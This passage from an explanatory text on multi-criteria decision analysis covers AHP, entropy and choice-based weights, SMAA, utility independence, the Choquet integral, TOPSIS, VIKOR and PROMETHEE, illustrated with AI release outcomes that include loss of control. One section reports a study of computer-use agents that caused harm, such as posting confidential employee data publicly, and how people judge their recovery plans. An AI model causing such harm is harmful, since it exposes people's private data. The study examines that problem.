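To get weights from the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), the decision-maker compares the criteria in pairs on Thomas Saaty's scale from 1 to 9. A 1 means equally important, 3 moderately more important, 5 strongly, 7 very strongly and 9 extremely. *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility* (Zhang, Bellamy and Varshney, 2020) proposed the method for a hypothetical AI system that approves loans. The policy-maker would compare profit with two measures of fairness to young applicants, and an algorithm would look for the approval thresholds that best fitted the resulting weights.

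The analyst puts the answers into a matrix in which aᵢⱼ is the importance of criterion i relative to j, and aⱼᵢ = 1/aᵢⱼ. The weights are the entries of the matrix's principal eigenvector, scaled to add up to 1. With three criteria, the analyst gets the same weights by taking the cube root of the product of each row and dividing by the sum of the three roots. Suppose a decision-maker rates safety at 2 against benefit, benefit at 2 against reversibility, and safety at 3 against reversibility. The roots are ∛(1 × 2 × 3) = 1.82 for safety, 1 for benefit and 0.55 for reversibility, so the weights are 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. With these weights, C ranks first.

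These answers are slightly inconsistent, since 2 × 2 = 4 and the third answer was 3. Saaty's check measures how far a matrix departs from consistency. If all the answers fit together, the largest eigenvalue λ equals n, the number of criteria; otherwise it is larger. The analyst computes a consistency index and divides it by the average index of random matrices of the same size, which is about 0.58 for three criteria:

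CI = (λ − n)/(n − 1), CR = CI/0.58.

Here λ is 3.009 and the consistency ratio CR is about 0.01, well under the customary limit of 0.1.

Now suppose the decision-maker rates safety at 3 against benefit and benefit at 3 against reversibility, but rates safety and reversibility as equally important. The ratio rises to 0.48. The weights are still close to those of the first ranking, at 0.46, 0.32 and 0.22, so without the check it would be hard to tell that the answers contradict each other.

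Passing the check shows only that the answers agree with one another. A person who compares "safety" with "benefit" in the abstract may answer consistently and still give weights that don't fit the ranges in the table. The Government Analysis Function therefore has people compare pairs of swings, so their answers can still be checked for consistency. It adds that such techniques take longer and produce numbers that are harder to explain.

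### Weights computed from the spread of the data

Some methods take no preferences from anyone and calculate the weights from the scores. The reasoning is that a criterion on which all the alternatives score alike can't help anyone choose between them. In the usual form of *entropy weighting*, the analyst divides each of the m scores on a criterion by their total to get shares pᵢ, and then computes

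e = −(1/ln m) Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

The value e equals 1 if all the shares are the same and falls as they become more uneven. The criterion's weight is proportional to 1 − e.

For the running table, entropy weighting gives weights of 0.26 for safety, 0.36 for benefit and 0.38 for reversibility. Safety gets the least because four of the five outcomes score at least 60 on it. C still ranks first. But if the analyst deletes B, the catastrophe, and leaves every other score alone, the weight on safety drops to 0.03, because the remaining outcomes are all fairly safe. The weight on benefit rises to 0.72, and A wins by 80 to 63. Entropy weighting considers only the size of a difference, whereas swing weighting also considers how much people care about it.

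Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, want automatic weights for military simulations, which run too many situations for a commander to judge each one. Their example is an autonomous weapon tested in two scenarios on two attributes. *Force protection* approximates the military advantage of attacking, and *proportionality* approximates the ethical side of the decision. They drew 300 values for each combination of scenario and attribute from an assumed distribution, as a stand-in for a real simulation. Scenario 1 averaged 15 on force protection and 4 on proportionality, and Scenario 2 averaged 8 and 10. The weights came from how much each attribute varied within each scenario:

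| Source of the weights | Force protection | Proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the variances | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Distance from an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Entropy compared between attributes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

Scenario 1 ranks first if force protection has more than 6/13 (about 46 per cent) of the weight. Only one weighting reverses the order, and it isn't purely data-based because it relies on an expert's expectations.

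None of the three formulas measures anything like a rate of exchange. The first gives more weight to an attribute whose variance is similar in both scenarios, although Akay and colleagues argue that such an attribute should get less. The second gives an attribute more weight the further the simulation's results are from the expert's prediction, so if the expert had predicted the variances of proportionality exactly, proportionality would have received zero weight. When there are only two attributes, the third always gives them equal weights, because the formulas for the two weights are then identical. Akay and colleagues accept that their weights differ from subjective importance. They assume that the decision-maker has already built importance into the scales, so a person still has to make the hardest judgement.

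### Weights estimated from people's choices

Instead of asking people for weights, a researcher can show them pairs of alternatives, record which one they choose, and work out which weights best predict the choices. A common model is logistic regression, in which the probability that a person chooses an alternative with attribute scores x₁ to xₙ is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ))).

The ratio of two coefficients β is a rate of exchange, like the ratio of two weights.

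*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this to AI agents that operate a computer and have done some damage, for example by posting confidential employee data in a public channel. Language models wrote 775 scenarios and possible recovery plans. In a first study, 20 people with programming skills explained which plans they preferred and why, and the researchers identified eight attributes in their answers. Then 230 people compared 1,130 pairs of plans, rating both plans on every attribute from 1 to 5 before choosing one.

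| Attribute of the plan | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.258 | 0.001 |
| Focus on the core problem | 0.249 | 0.002 |
| Avoiding side harms | 0.089 | 0.357 |
| Communication | 0.086 | 0.230 |
| Respect for user choice | 0.054 | 0.490 |
| Likelihood of success | −0.023 | 0.804 |
| Long-term resolution | −0.082 | 0.237 |
| Comprehensiveness | −0.319 | 0.002 |

One extra level of speed raised the odds that people would choose a plan by about 29%, and one extra level of comprehensiveness lowered them by 27%. Li and colleagues conclude that people prefer quick, targeted repairs to thorough ones.

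The negative coefficient is odd, because it implies that a plan gets worse by dealing with more of the harm. Li and colleagues suggest that thorough plans may seem complex or slow, but the regression already controls for each plan's perceived speed and focus. The coefficients that are not significant also need careful interpretation. The estimate for side harms has a standard error of 0.096, so its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.28. That range includes the estimate for speed, so we cannot conclude that people care less about side harms than about speed.

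The weights also changed with the situation. Communication and respect for user choice mattered more in scenarios about mental health support, speed mattered more in urban traffic routing, and communication mattered less on social media. A single set of weights for every AI system would miss these differences. For instance, reversibility might reasonably get more weight for a system that manages hospital records than for one that suggests recipes.

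Some evidence suggests that learning from choices helps. Li and colleagues trained a small model on the 1,130 comparisons and used it to select an agent's recovery plans in 50 test tasks. They estimated that human judges would prefer the resulting behaviour to that of the unaided agent 67 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent when an untrained language model selected the plans using a written list of the same eight attributes. The trained model apparently learned something about how to balance the attributes that was not in the list.

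But people disagreed a great deal about which plan was better. For 130 of the pairs, two people chose independently, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues regard this as a real difference in values, but it could also be noise from a difficult task. The study reports no repeat choices by the same person, which would help distinguish the two.

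### Trying every set of weights

An analyst who cannot get reliable weights can instead find which weights would rank each outcome first. *Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis* (SMAA) does this by drawing many sets of weights at random, ranking the outcomes with each set, and counting how often each outcome comes first, second and so on. *Surrogate Weight Research*, a survey of five decades of substitutes for exact weights, includes SMAA. With three criteria, the analyst doesn't need random draws, because all possible sets of weights form a triangle. An outcome's share of wins is the share of the triangle's area in which it has the highest weighted total.

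| Outcome | Wins, all weights equally likely | Wins if safety ≥ benefit ≥ reversibility | Wins, all weights, after deleting B and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| E: shutdown | 43% | 17% | 57% |
| A: wide release that works | 36% | 42% | 24% |
| C: staged rollout that works | 22% | 41% | 19% |

Shutdown wins most often, and the winner under the original weights wins least often. (The first column adds up to 101 because of rounding.) But the share of wins is a misleading measure of C, which ranks first or second whatever the weights. Whenever A or E comes first, the other is third or lower. Someone who wants to avoid a result that others would reject outright could therefore prefer C.

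SMAA can also report the average weights that make an outcome win, which suggests what its supporters value. For A, these are 0.27 for safety, 0.59 for benefit and 0.15 for reversibility. For E, they are 0.40, 0.12 and 0.48, so the typical case for shutdown in this table rests even more on reversibility than on safety. For C, the three weights are nearly equal.

Shutdown's 43 per cent share depends on the assumption that all weights are equally likely, so it should not be read as the probability that shutdown is best. Hardly anyone believes that a weight of 0.02 on safety is as plausible as one of 0.5, and agreeing on just the order of the criteria cuts the share to 17 per cent (second column). The share also depends on the range each scale covers. In the third column, the analyst has deleted B, which never wins, and stretched the scales. Shutdown's share rises from 43 to 57 per cent because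 treating all weights equally now implies different rates of exchange between the criteria.

### Whose weights count

All the methods that take weights from people leave open which people to ask. The Department for Communities and Local Government calls this choice ultimately political. It suggests that weights for public decisions should broadly reflect the informed preferences of people as a whole, but its procedure leaves the final decision to the decision-maker or to participants with a broad view, who are often the most senior. The Government Analysis Function also says it is often appropriate to limit weighting to people with a strategic perspective. If an AI developer followed this advice, its executives, who have a financial interest in release, would set the weights.

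Users and the people who bear the risks might well choose other weights. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar conflict over an AI system that advises on bail. A defendant wants no one refused bail by mistake, a judge wants no one released who will commit another crime, and society may worry most about bias against disadvantaged groups. Estimating weights from people's choices doesn't avoid the problem. Li and colleagues asked their participants to imagine that the harm had happened to them, but all of them lived in the United States, spoke English as their first language, and had a degree and programming skills.

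Suppose a developer holds the weights 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and a group that would bear the risk holds 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The developer prefers wide release (A) to shutdown (E) by 46 points, and the other group prefers shutdown to wide release by 26. Averaging the weights gives 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2, which produce scores of 75.5 for C, 75 for A and 65 for E. Neither party puts C first, and each puts the other's favourite well below its own, but a reader who saw only the averages would think that the parties were almost indifferent between C and A and cared moderately about every criterion.

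The average weights also depend on who is on the panel, so whoever selects its members can decide which option wins without changing any scores. If three of five members share the developer's weights and two share the other group's, the averages are 0.42, 0.40 and 0.18, and A wins by 77.2 to 74.4.

Averaging people's weights also hides differences in how much they have at stake. Each person's weights add up to 1, so they show only how that person compares swings with one another. A developer who would lose a year's revenue and a bystander who could lose their life therefore have equal influence on the average. An analyst could give the bystander's weights more influence, but would have to judge how to compare different people's stakes, and neither swing weighting nor pairwise comparison provides a way to do that.

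If people can't agree on the weights, the Department for Communities and Local Government recommends running the analysis separately with two or more sets of weights, because people sometimes agree on an option even when they disagree on the weights. Here both parties rank C second, so they might settle on it as a compromise. The separate rankings would still show how much each had given up.

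## When the criteria are not independent

A weighted sum applies the same weights to every outcome in the table. With weights of 0.5 for safety, 0.3 for benefit and 0.2 for reversibility, each point of benefit adds 0.3 to an outcome's total, whatever its other scores are. B, the wide release that ends in loss of control, therefore totals 9 points, all from benefit, although its safety is zero and nobody can stop the system any more. Anyone who finds those 9 points absurd is rejecting preferential independence, the assumption that trade-offs among some criteria do not depend on the levels of the others.

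People also call criteria "not independent" when two of them measure the same concern, or when their scores tend to rise and fall together. Each of these problems needs its own remedy, and only dependence in value makes it wrong to add scores across criteria.

### Overlap and double counting

Suppose an analyst adds a fourth column to the running table, "ease of withdrawal", which is the same concern as reversibility under another name, and gives it the same scores and weight. The weights now add up to 1.2, so the analyst divides every total by 1.2. C (the staged rollout that works) gets 75.8, E (shutdown) gets 75, and A (the wide release that works) gets 65. Counting the same concern twice has moved shutdown from third place to within a point of the lead, without any new information about it.

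This is *double counting*, a mistake in the weights rather than in adding the scores. The analyst can fix it by deleting one of the two columns or by splitting the original weight of 0.2 between them. Either change restores the first ranking.

Partial overlap is harder to spot. In the running table, a safety score of 0 means loss of control and a reversibility score of 0 means that nobody can withdraw the system, so B loses points in both columns for what is partly the same fact. That is a mistake if the decision-maker values reversibility only as a way to limit harm, in which case they should count it under safety and drop the reversibility column. If they also want people to be free to change their minds later, they have a reason to keep both columns.

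### Correlation across outcomes

Safety and reversibility have a correlation of 0.79 across the five outcomes, but only 0.52 without B. The correlation describes which combinations happen to be in the table. It does not measure how the decision-maker values the two criteria, because deleting a row changes the correlation without changing anyone's preferences.

Correlated scores often have a common cause. In the crayfish study by Sahlin and colleagues, a failed attempt to remove the species gave the worst scores for both ecological impact and how long it would last. People may still have separate reasons to care about a harm's severity and its duration. If they do, and if the value of each doesn't depend on the other, a weighted sum can combine the two criteria even when their scores are strongly correlated.

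### Questions that test for independence

Decision theorists distinguish three conditions, and an analyst can test each one with a question.

| Condition | What it requires | A question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Preferential independence of safety and benefit | The trade-off between them is the same at every level of reversibility | With reversibility at 20, how much benefit would you give up to raise safety from 80 to 90? Does the answer change with reversibility at 100? |
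| Utility independence of benefit | Preferences among gambles on benefit alone are the same at every level of safety and reversibility | Which certain level of benefit is as good as an even chance of 0 or 100, when safety and reversibility are both 100? And when both are 50? |
| Additive independence | Only the chances of each criterion's levels matter, not which levels occur together | With reversibility unchanged, do you care whether you face an even chance of full safety and full benefit or neither, or an even chance of full safety alone or full benefit alone? |

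Utility independence is the stronger of the first two conditions. *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* (Keeney, 1976) explains that a guaranteed result is a gamble with one possible outcome, so a group of criteria that passes the test for all gambles also passes it for guaranteed results. The reverse does not hold, because a person's trade-offs may stay constant while their willingness to take risks changes.

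Additive independence is a still stronger condition. Both gambles in the last row give a one-half chance of full safety and a one-half chance of full benefit. A person who prefers the first gamble wants safety and benefit together, while a person who prefers the second wants to be sure of getting at least one. Only someone who is indifferent between the gambles can add their utilities for safety and benefit.

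People without technical training can answer questions about gambles. Keeney put such questions to the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and had to balance shortages against blood that passed its legal time limit. She had no formal scientific training, and he felt that the procedure went very smoothly.

### Why independent trade-offs lead to a sum

Preferential independence is enough to justify a weighted sum for outcomes that are certain. The economist Gérard Debreu established the result in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1959). Suppose that at least three criteria matter, that preferences are complete, consistent and continuous, and that every group of criteria is preferentially independent of the rest. Then there are functions v₁ to vₙ, one for each criterion, such that outcome x is at least as good as outcome y exactly when

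v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ) ≥ v₁(y₁) + … + vₙ(yₙ).

These functions already include the weights. An analyst can multiply all the functions by the same positive number or add a constant to any of them, but any other change alters the preferences they describe.

Independence lets the decision-maker use one criterion to measure the others. Starting with a small rise in reversibility, say from 0 to 10, the decision-maker finds the rise in safety that exactly makes up for losing it, then the next such rise in safety, and so on up the scale. These steps remain equal at every level of benefit because the trade-off between safety and reversibility does not depend on benefit. The decision-maker then uses the same rise in reversibility to divide the benefit scale into steps. A step of safety and a step of benefit are each worth that rise, so they are worth the same as each other anywhere on the two scales.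 The decision-maker can then use a step of safety to measure reversibility. The number of steps on each criterion gives its score, and the outcome with more steps in total is better.

With only two criteria, safety can be measured only against benefit, and steps in safety that are equal when measured against one part of the benefit scale may be unequal against another. An additive formula then also requires the Thomsen condition, which rules out such inconsistencies. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* proves that independence alone is sufficient only if at least three criteria are "solvable", which roughly means that their levels can vary finely enough to match any difference on the others. A reversibility scale with four described levels would probably not be solvable, so the formula would be an approximation.

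Testing every group of criteria would take a long time, but a theorem W. M. Gorman published in 1968 reduces the number of tests needed. As Keeney sets it out, if two overlapping groups are each preferentially independent of everything outside them, then so are their union, their overlap and the parts they do not share. In the running example, the analyst therefore needs to check only that the trade-off between safety and benefit does not depend on reversibility, and that the trade-off between benefit and reversibility does not depend on safety.

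The theorem guarantees that suitable scores exist, but an evaluator's direct ratings may not be those scores. This is another reason to check the ratings against actual trade-offs.

### What benefit is worth after loss of control

Outcome B fails the second test for many people. When safety is high, a decision-maker might give up 30 points of benefit only for a large gain in reversibility, but might do so for even the slightest chance of undoing the result when people have lost control of the system.

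The weighted sum puts B 9 points ahead of a hypothetical outcome B′ that is the same except that its benefit is 0. One argument for giving B some lead is that the people the system cured or helped before the disaster did gain, and a catastrophe that follows some good years is better than one that follows none. The argument against is that a bad enough loss of control takes those gains away from the same people. The disagreement is partly about what happens in B, which the table describes in only a few words.

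Someone who prefers B to B′ can still dispute the size of its lead. With these weights, 30 points of benefit make up for 18 points of safety in both B and C. In C, this trades useful services against a modest amount of harm, but in B it treats some temporary gains as worth as much as moving nearly a fifth of the way from loss of control to no harm.

The 9 points do not affect B's rank, because D, the staged rollout with a contained incident, is far ahead with 54. But they would affect any later calculation that combined the totals with probabilities. A rule that removes them may also change the totals of other outcomes.

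### Keeney's multiplicative form

A decision-maker who fails only the test for additive independence can use a formula that is almost as simple as a sum. According to a theorem in Keeney's 1975 survey, the utility function must be either additive or multiplicative if there are three or more criteria, one of them is utility independent of the rest, and every pair that includes it is preferentially independent of the others. His original paper, *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974), points out that this takes only as many assumptions as there are criteria. The multiplicative form is

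1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂) … (1 + Kkₙuₙ),

where u is the outcome's utility, uᵢ is its utility on criterion i, and both run from 0 to 1. The constant kᵢ is the utility of an outcome that is at its best on criterion i and at its worst on all the others. If k is 0.3 for safety, the decision-maker is indifferent between full safety with nothing else and a 30 per cent chance of the best level on everything, with the worst level on everything otherwise.

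The kᵢ determine the constant K, because an outcome that is best on every criterion must have a utility of 1. If the kᵢ add up to 1, the formula reduces to a sum. If they add up to less than 1, K is positive and the criteria reinforce one another. If they add up to more than 1, K lies between −1 and 0 and the criteria can substitute for one another.

Suppose that k is 0.3 for safety, 0.2 for benefit and 0.1 for reversibility. Then 1 + K = (1 + 0.3K)(1 + 0.2K)(1 + 0.1K), which simplifies to 0.006K² + 0.11K − 0.4 = 0 and gives K ≈ 3.11. If the utility on each criterion is its score divided by 100, the product for C is 1.84 × 1.37 × 1.22 = 3.08. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 3.11 gives C an overall utility of 0.67. The additive column below uses weights in the same proportions, 3 : 2 : 1.

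| Outcome | Multiplicative | Additive |
|---|---|---|
| C: staged rollout that works | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| A: wide release that works | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| E: shutdown | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| D: staged rollout with a contained incident | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| B: wide release that ends in loss of control | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The multiplicative form breaks the tie between C and A in favour of C, whose scores are more even. Shutdown's utility falls the most, by about 0.17 before rounding, because shutdown has no benefit that its safety and reversibility can reinforce. Raising benefit from its lowest to its highest level adds 0.51 to the utility of an outcome with full safety and reversibility, but only 0.20 to that of an outcome with neither.

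B still gets 0.06 for benefit, so the formula does not represent the view that benefit is worth nothing after loss of control. No choice of constants can represent that view if benefit has a positive k. Utility independence allows the value of benefit to shrink when the other criteria are bad, but not to disappear. The multiplicative form also keeps preferential independence. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the product into a sum, so for outcomes known with certainty it gives the same ranking as adding up ln(1 + Kkᵢuᵢ) over the criteria.

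Another limitation of the single K is that it makes every pair of criteria interact in the same direction. Safety and benefit might well reinforce each other, while safety and reversibility might substitute for each other, since people have less need to withdraw a system that does no harm. Keeney (1975), in *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, describes a case in which one direction seemed to fit. He helped Woodward-Clyde, a group of engineering consultancies, measure its executives' preferences over ten criteria. The kᵢ added up to 4.5, which put K close to −1. The planning committee felt that if the company retained enough earnings, it could take care of the other criteria later. Committee members felt this less strongly when they thought about longer periods.

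The *multilinear* form removes this restriction by giving each group of criteria its own constant. In an early study that Keeney describes, researchers used it to model how 20 United States Air Force pilots judged the safety of a landing from cloud height, visibility and remaining fuel. With three criteria, they needed eight constants for each pilot. They compared the resulting functions with the pilots' choices within 40 pairs of situations and found the results satisfactory.

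### Multiplying the scores

A simpler idea is to multiply the scores, so that a zero on safety cancels everything else. In a *weighted product*, the analyst raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

V(x) = v₁(x)^w₁ × v₂(x)^w₂ × … × vₙ(x)^wₙ.

With the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, C gets 75.8, A gets 64.8 and D gets 53.1. B gets 0, as intended. But shutdown also gets 0, because its benefit is 0, so the formula ranks it equal to loss of control and below a staged rollout with an incident. The weighted product gives 0 to any outcome that scores 0 on any criterion, but the objection to B's 9 points was only that benefit is worthless without safety.

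The result is also very sensitive to the zeros. If the analyst replaces every 0 in the table with 1, shutdown rises from 0 to 25.1 and B to 2.8. A weighted sum would hardly change. Multiplication needs scales with a true zero, but the 0 for safety marks only the worst outcome the analyst chose to describe.

Multiplying positive scores does not account for dependence in value between the criteria. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, note that taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. The weighted product therefore assumes the same independent trade-offs as a weighted sum, with the scores on a different scale.

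### The Choquet integral

The *Choquet integral* allows different pairs of criteria to interact in different ways. The analyst assigns a weight to each criterion and to every group of criteria. To evaluate an outcome, the analyst sorts its scores from lowest to highest and counts the lowest in full, since the outcome scores at least that much on every criterion. The analyst then multiplies each increase from one score to the next by the weight of the group of criteria on which the outcome scores at least the higher amount, and adds the results to the lowest score.

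To express the view that benefit is worthless without safety, the analyst could use these weights:

| Group of criteria | Weight |
|---|---|
| Safety alone | 0.5 |
| Benefit alone | 0 |
| Reversibility alone | 0.2 |
| Safety and benefit | 0.8 |
| Safety and reversibility | 0.7 |
| Benefit and reversibility | 0.2 |
| All three | 1 |

In A, all three criteria reach 20, which gives 20 points. Safety and benefit both go on to 80, which adds 60 × 0.8 = 48. Only benefit reaches 100, and benefit alone has no weight, so A's total is 68. In this case, the whole calculation is equivalent to

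V = 0.5 × safety + 0.2 × reversibility + 0.3 × the smaller of safety and benefit.

Benefit now counts only up to the level of safety. B's total drops to 0. C, E and D keep their totals of 77, 70 and 54 because none of them has more benefit than safety. A, the wide release that works, drops from 74 to 68, which puts it behind shutdown (E). A decision-maker who adopted this rule because of the worst outcome would also change the order near the top.

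This result depends on comparing a safety score with a benefit score, which a weighted sum never does. The comparison assumes that 80 for safety is as good as 80 for benefit, although the evaluators set the two scales separately. If loss of control is a hundred times as harmful as a successful wide release, A's safety score should be 99, as the discussion of anchors showed. A would then lose almost nothing from the new rule.

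The number of weights is a more practical obstacle. With n criteria, a weighted sum has n − 1 free weights, since the last one follows from the others, and a Choquet integral has 2ⁿ − 2. For three criteria, the weighted sum has 2 and the Choquet integral has 6. For seven, they have 6 and 126. Analysts often consider interactions only between pairs, which leaves 21 interactions for seven criteria in addition to the ordinary weights. Few decision-makers could reliably answer enough questions to set them all, so some analysts estimate the interactions from the data instead.

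### A country index with correlated criteria

Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, examined the 2023 Global AI Index, in which the news company Tortoise Media ranked 62 countries by AI capacity. The index was a weighted sum of seven criteria. Research had the largest weight (0.26), followed by commercial ventures (0.24). Countries' research scores were correlated with their scores for commercial ventures (0.86), development (0.85) and talent (0.76).

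Campello and colleagues argue that adding up scores on highly correlated criteria counts the same information twice, so research should have had less influence. They kept Tortoise's weights as the overall importance of each criterion and used a Choquet integral in which every pair had a negative interaction proportional to its correlation. A country with high scores on two correlated criteria then gets less credit for the second.

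Two pairs of neighbours in the top ten swapped places, Canada with South Korea and Israel with Germany. Over the whole list, about a fifth of all pairs of countries changed order (the reported distance between the rankings was 0.21). Moving 0.01 of weight from operating environment to infrastructure in the original index also made Canada and South Korea swap places. When Campello and colleagues drew the weights at random instead, the weighted sum and this version of the Choquet integral produced the same top ten. For the leading countries at least, the choice of weights mattered more than the correction for correlation.

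The argument for the correction is also incomplete. A high correlation between research and commercial ventures means that countries strong in one tend to be strong in the other, not that the second strength is worth less to a country that already has the first. A government that wants scientific discoveries and new companies has reason to count both in full, even if every country with one has the other.

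Campello and colleagues have a better case if both columns are just imperfect measurements of one hidden quantity, such as AI capacity. But the correlation would look the same if research caused commercial success and people valued each for its own sake. To tell these cases apart, an analyst has to ask what each criterion is for.

### Redefining the criteria

Many analysts would respond to a failed independence test by changing the criteria before they change the formula. For example, at Woodward-Clyde, Keeney and a vice-president of one of the firms began with twelve criteria. The planning committee dropped one, the ability to attract shareholders' investment, because retained earnings and pay already covered it. The analysts merged two others, both about the retirement plan, that served the same objective.

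They also considered splitting basic pay into three criteria, one for each level of staff, but found that these would not be independent. If senior staff had received large rises, it seemed fair to give up more of the company's earnings to bring junior staff up to a similar level, so the value of a junior rise depended on the senior ones. The analysts therefore kept a single criterion for basic pay and trusted the committee to consider fairness when judging it. Basic and incentive pay still overlapped slightly, which the analysts accepted as a reasonable approximation.

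The crayfish study might have benefited from a similar merger. Sahlin and colleagues added the score for ecological impact to the score for its duration, but an extra year surely matters more when the impact is severe, and an impact of zero has no duration. A single criterion for total damage over time would avoid this dependence. The researchers acknowledge that adding the scores considerably restricts the preferences an expert can express, but they chose this method because the alternatives would have made the questioning far more complicated.

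In the running example, the analyst could redefine benefit as what people gain and can keep under a system they still control. B would then score 0 for benefit and 0 overall, the other totals would stay the same, and the analyst could keep using a weighted sum with three weights. Alternatively, Keeney's survey suggests using separate formulas for separate regions of the table, such as one for outcomes in which people keep control and one for the rest.

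The drawback of redefining benefit is that it moves a judgement about value into a score. An economist who estimates the benefit of a release would also have to judge whether people will keep control, and a reader who saw only the 0 could not tell whether B brought no gains or brought gains that the analyst had decided not to count. The new definition also leaves A's benefit at 100. Someone who thinks a safety score of 80 puts part of that benefit at risk would have to lower the benefit score too, and a reduction of 14 points would be enough to put shutdown ahead of A.

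## Different methods, different rankings

Every formula so far gives an outcome a total that depends only on that outcome's own scores. Several popular methods compare outcomes with each other, so their results also depend on which other outcomes are in the table. Danielson (2023), in *Popularity of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Methods*, counted 6,835 papers on the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), more than 4,900 on TOPSIS, around 1,500 on VIKOR and about 1,400 on PROMETHEE. Only about 400 named simple weighted scoring, although many people use it without naming it.

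*HugSelect* (2026), a tool for choosing among AI models, uses a weighted sum by default because it is simple, but lets its operators use TOPSIS or PROMETHEE instead. Switching methods can change the ranking in the running example, where the weights are 0.5 for safety, 0.3 for benefit and 0.2 for reversibility.

### TOPSIS: distance from an ideal

The Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution (TOPSIS), which Hwang and Yoon published in 1981, ranks outcomes by how close they are to an imaginary best outcome and how far they are from an imaginary worst one. Costa, Lima and colleagues (2026), in *TOPSIS-RAD*, set out the original procedure. For C, the staged rollout that works, it goes like this:

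1. The analyst divides each score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores in its column, a step called *vector normalization*. For safety the divisor is √(80² + 0² + 90² + 60² + 100²) = 167.6, so C's 90 becomes 0.537.
2. The analyst multiplies each result by the criterion's weight. C becomes (0.268, 0.142, 0.102).
3. The best value in each column makes up the ideal point, (0.298, 0.236, 0.145), and the worst value in each column makes up the anti-ideal point, (0, 0, 0).
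4. The analyst measures the straight-line distance from C to both points. It is d⁺ = 0.108 from the ideal and d⁻ = 0.320 from the anti-ideal.
5. C's closeness to the ideal is d⁻/(d⁺ + d⁻) = 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The wide release that works (A) scores 0.72, shutdown (E) 0.58, the contained incident (D) 0.53 and loss of control (B) 0.16. This is the same order as in the weighted sum.

The two methods still make different assumptions. Vector normalization changes the decision-maker's exchange rates between criteria. Most of the safety scores are high, so safety has a larger divisor than benefit, and a point of safety is worth 1.26 points of benefit instead of 1.67. The division also assumes that the scores have a true zero, because adding 100 to every safety score would change the safety divisor and therefore safety's influence.

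Straight-line distance also penalises one large shortfall more than several small ones with the same total. C falls short of the ideal on all three criteria, by amounts that add up to 0.168, but its straight-line distance is only 0.108. Shutdown falls short only on benefit, so its distance equals that shortfall, 0.236. Someone who prefers balanced outcomes might welcome this effect, but nobody in the running example has expressed that preference.

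### VIKOR: total and worst shortfall

VIKOR, whose name abbreviates the Serbian for "multi-criteria optimisation and compromise solution", explicitly accounts for large shortfalls. For each outcome, the analyst calculates the shortfall from the best score on each criterion, multiplies it by the criterion's weight, and records both the sum of the weighted shortfalls and the largest one. The analyst then rescales each of these two numbers from 0 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst, and usually averages them.

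C has the lowest total shortfall, at 23 points, and the lowest maximum shortfall, at 12, so its result is 0. A gets 0.07, D 0.27, E 0.29 and B 1. D, the contained incident, therefore ranks just ahead of E, shutdown, although D's shortfalls total 46 points and E's total 30. This is because E's 30 points are all on benefit, while D's largest shortfall on any criterion is 20.

With five outcomes, VIKOR also requires the leader to have an advantage of at least 0.25 to stand alone, so an analyst would report C and A together as compromise solutions. Reporting both is more honest than naming a single winner, because errors in the scores can easily reverse their order.

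### PROMETHEE: wins and losses in pairs

The Preference Ranking Organization Method for Enrichment of Evaluations (PROMETHEE), which Jean-Pierre Brans introduced in 1982, compares the outcomes two at a time. Its second version, PROMETHEE II, produces a complete ranking:

1. For each criterion, the analyst chooses a *preference function*, which converts the difference between two scores into a number from 0 (no preference) to 1 (full preference). The simplest one gives 1 to the higher score, however small the difference.
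2. For each pair of outcomes a and b, the analyst multiplies these numbers by the weights and adds them: π(a,b) = Σ wᵢPᵢ(a,b).
3. The *net flow* of a is its average lead over the other m − 1 outcomes: φ(a) = (1/(m − 1)) Σ [π(a,b) − π(b,a)].

With the simplest preference function, π(a,b) is the total weight of the criteria on which a is better:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Against E | Net flow |
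|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: staged rollout that works | 0.7 | 1 | – | 1 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| E: shutdown | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | – | 0.40 |
| A: wide release that works | – | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| D: staged rollout with a contained incident | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | – | 0.3 | −0.25 |
| B: wide release that ends in loss of control | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.85 |

Shutdown beats every other outcome by 0.7 to 0.3 because it is always better on safety and reversibility. It therefore comes first under a rule that selects the outcome that wins all its head-to-head comparisons. But PROMETHEE II ranks C above shutdown, because C beats B and D on every criterion and gets full credit for both wins, while shutdown loses the 0.3 for benefit in every comparison.

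Both results differ from the weighted sum because the methods behind them ignore the size of the differences. Shutdown's 10-point lead over C on safety counts for 0.5, while C's 60-point lead on benefit counts for 0.3. If shutdown scored only 91 for safety and 71 for reversibility, one point above C on each, and still 0 for benefit, it would beat C by the same 0.7 to 0.3, although its weighted sum would be 59.7 against C's 77.

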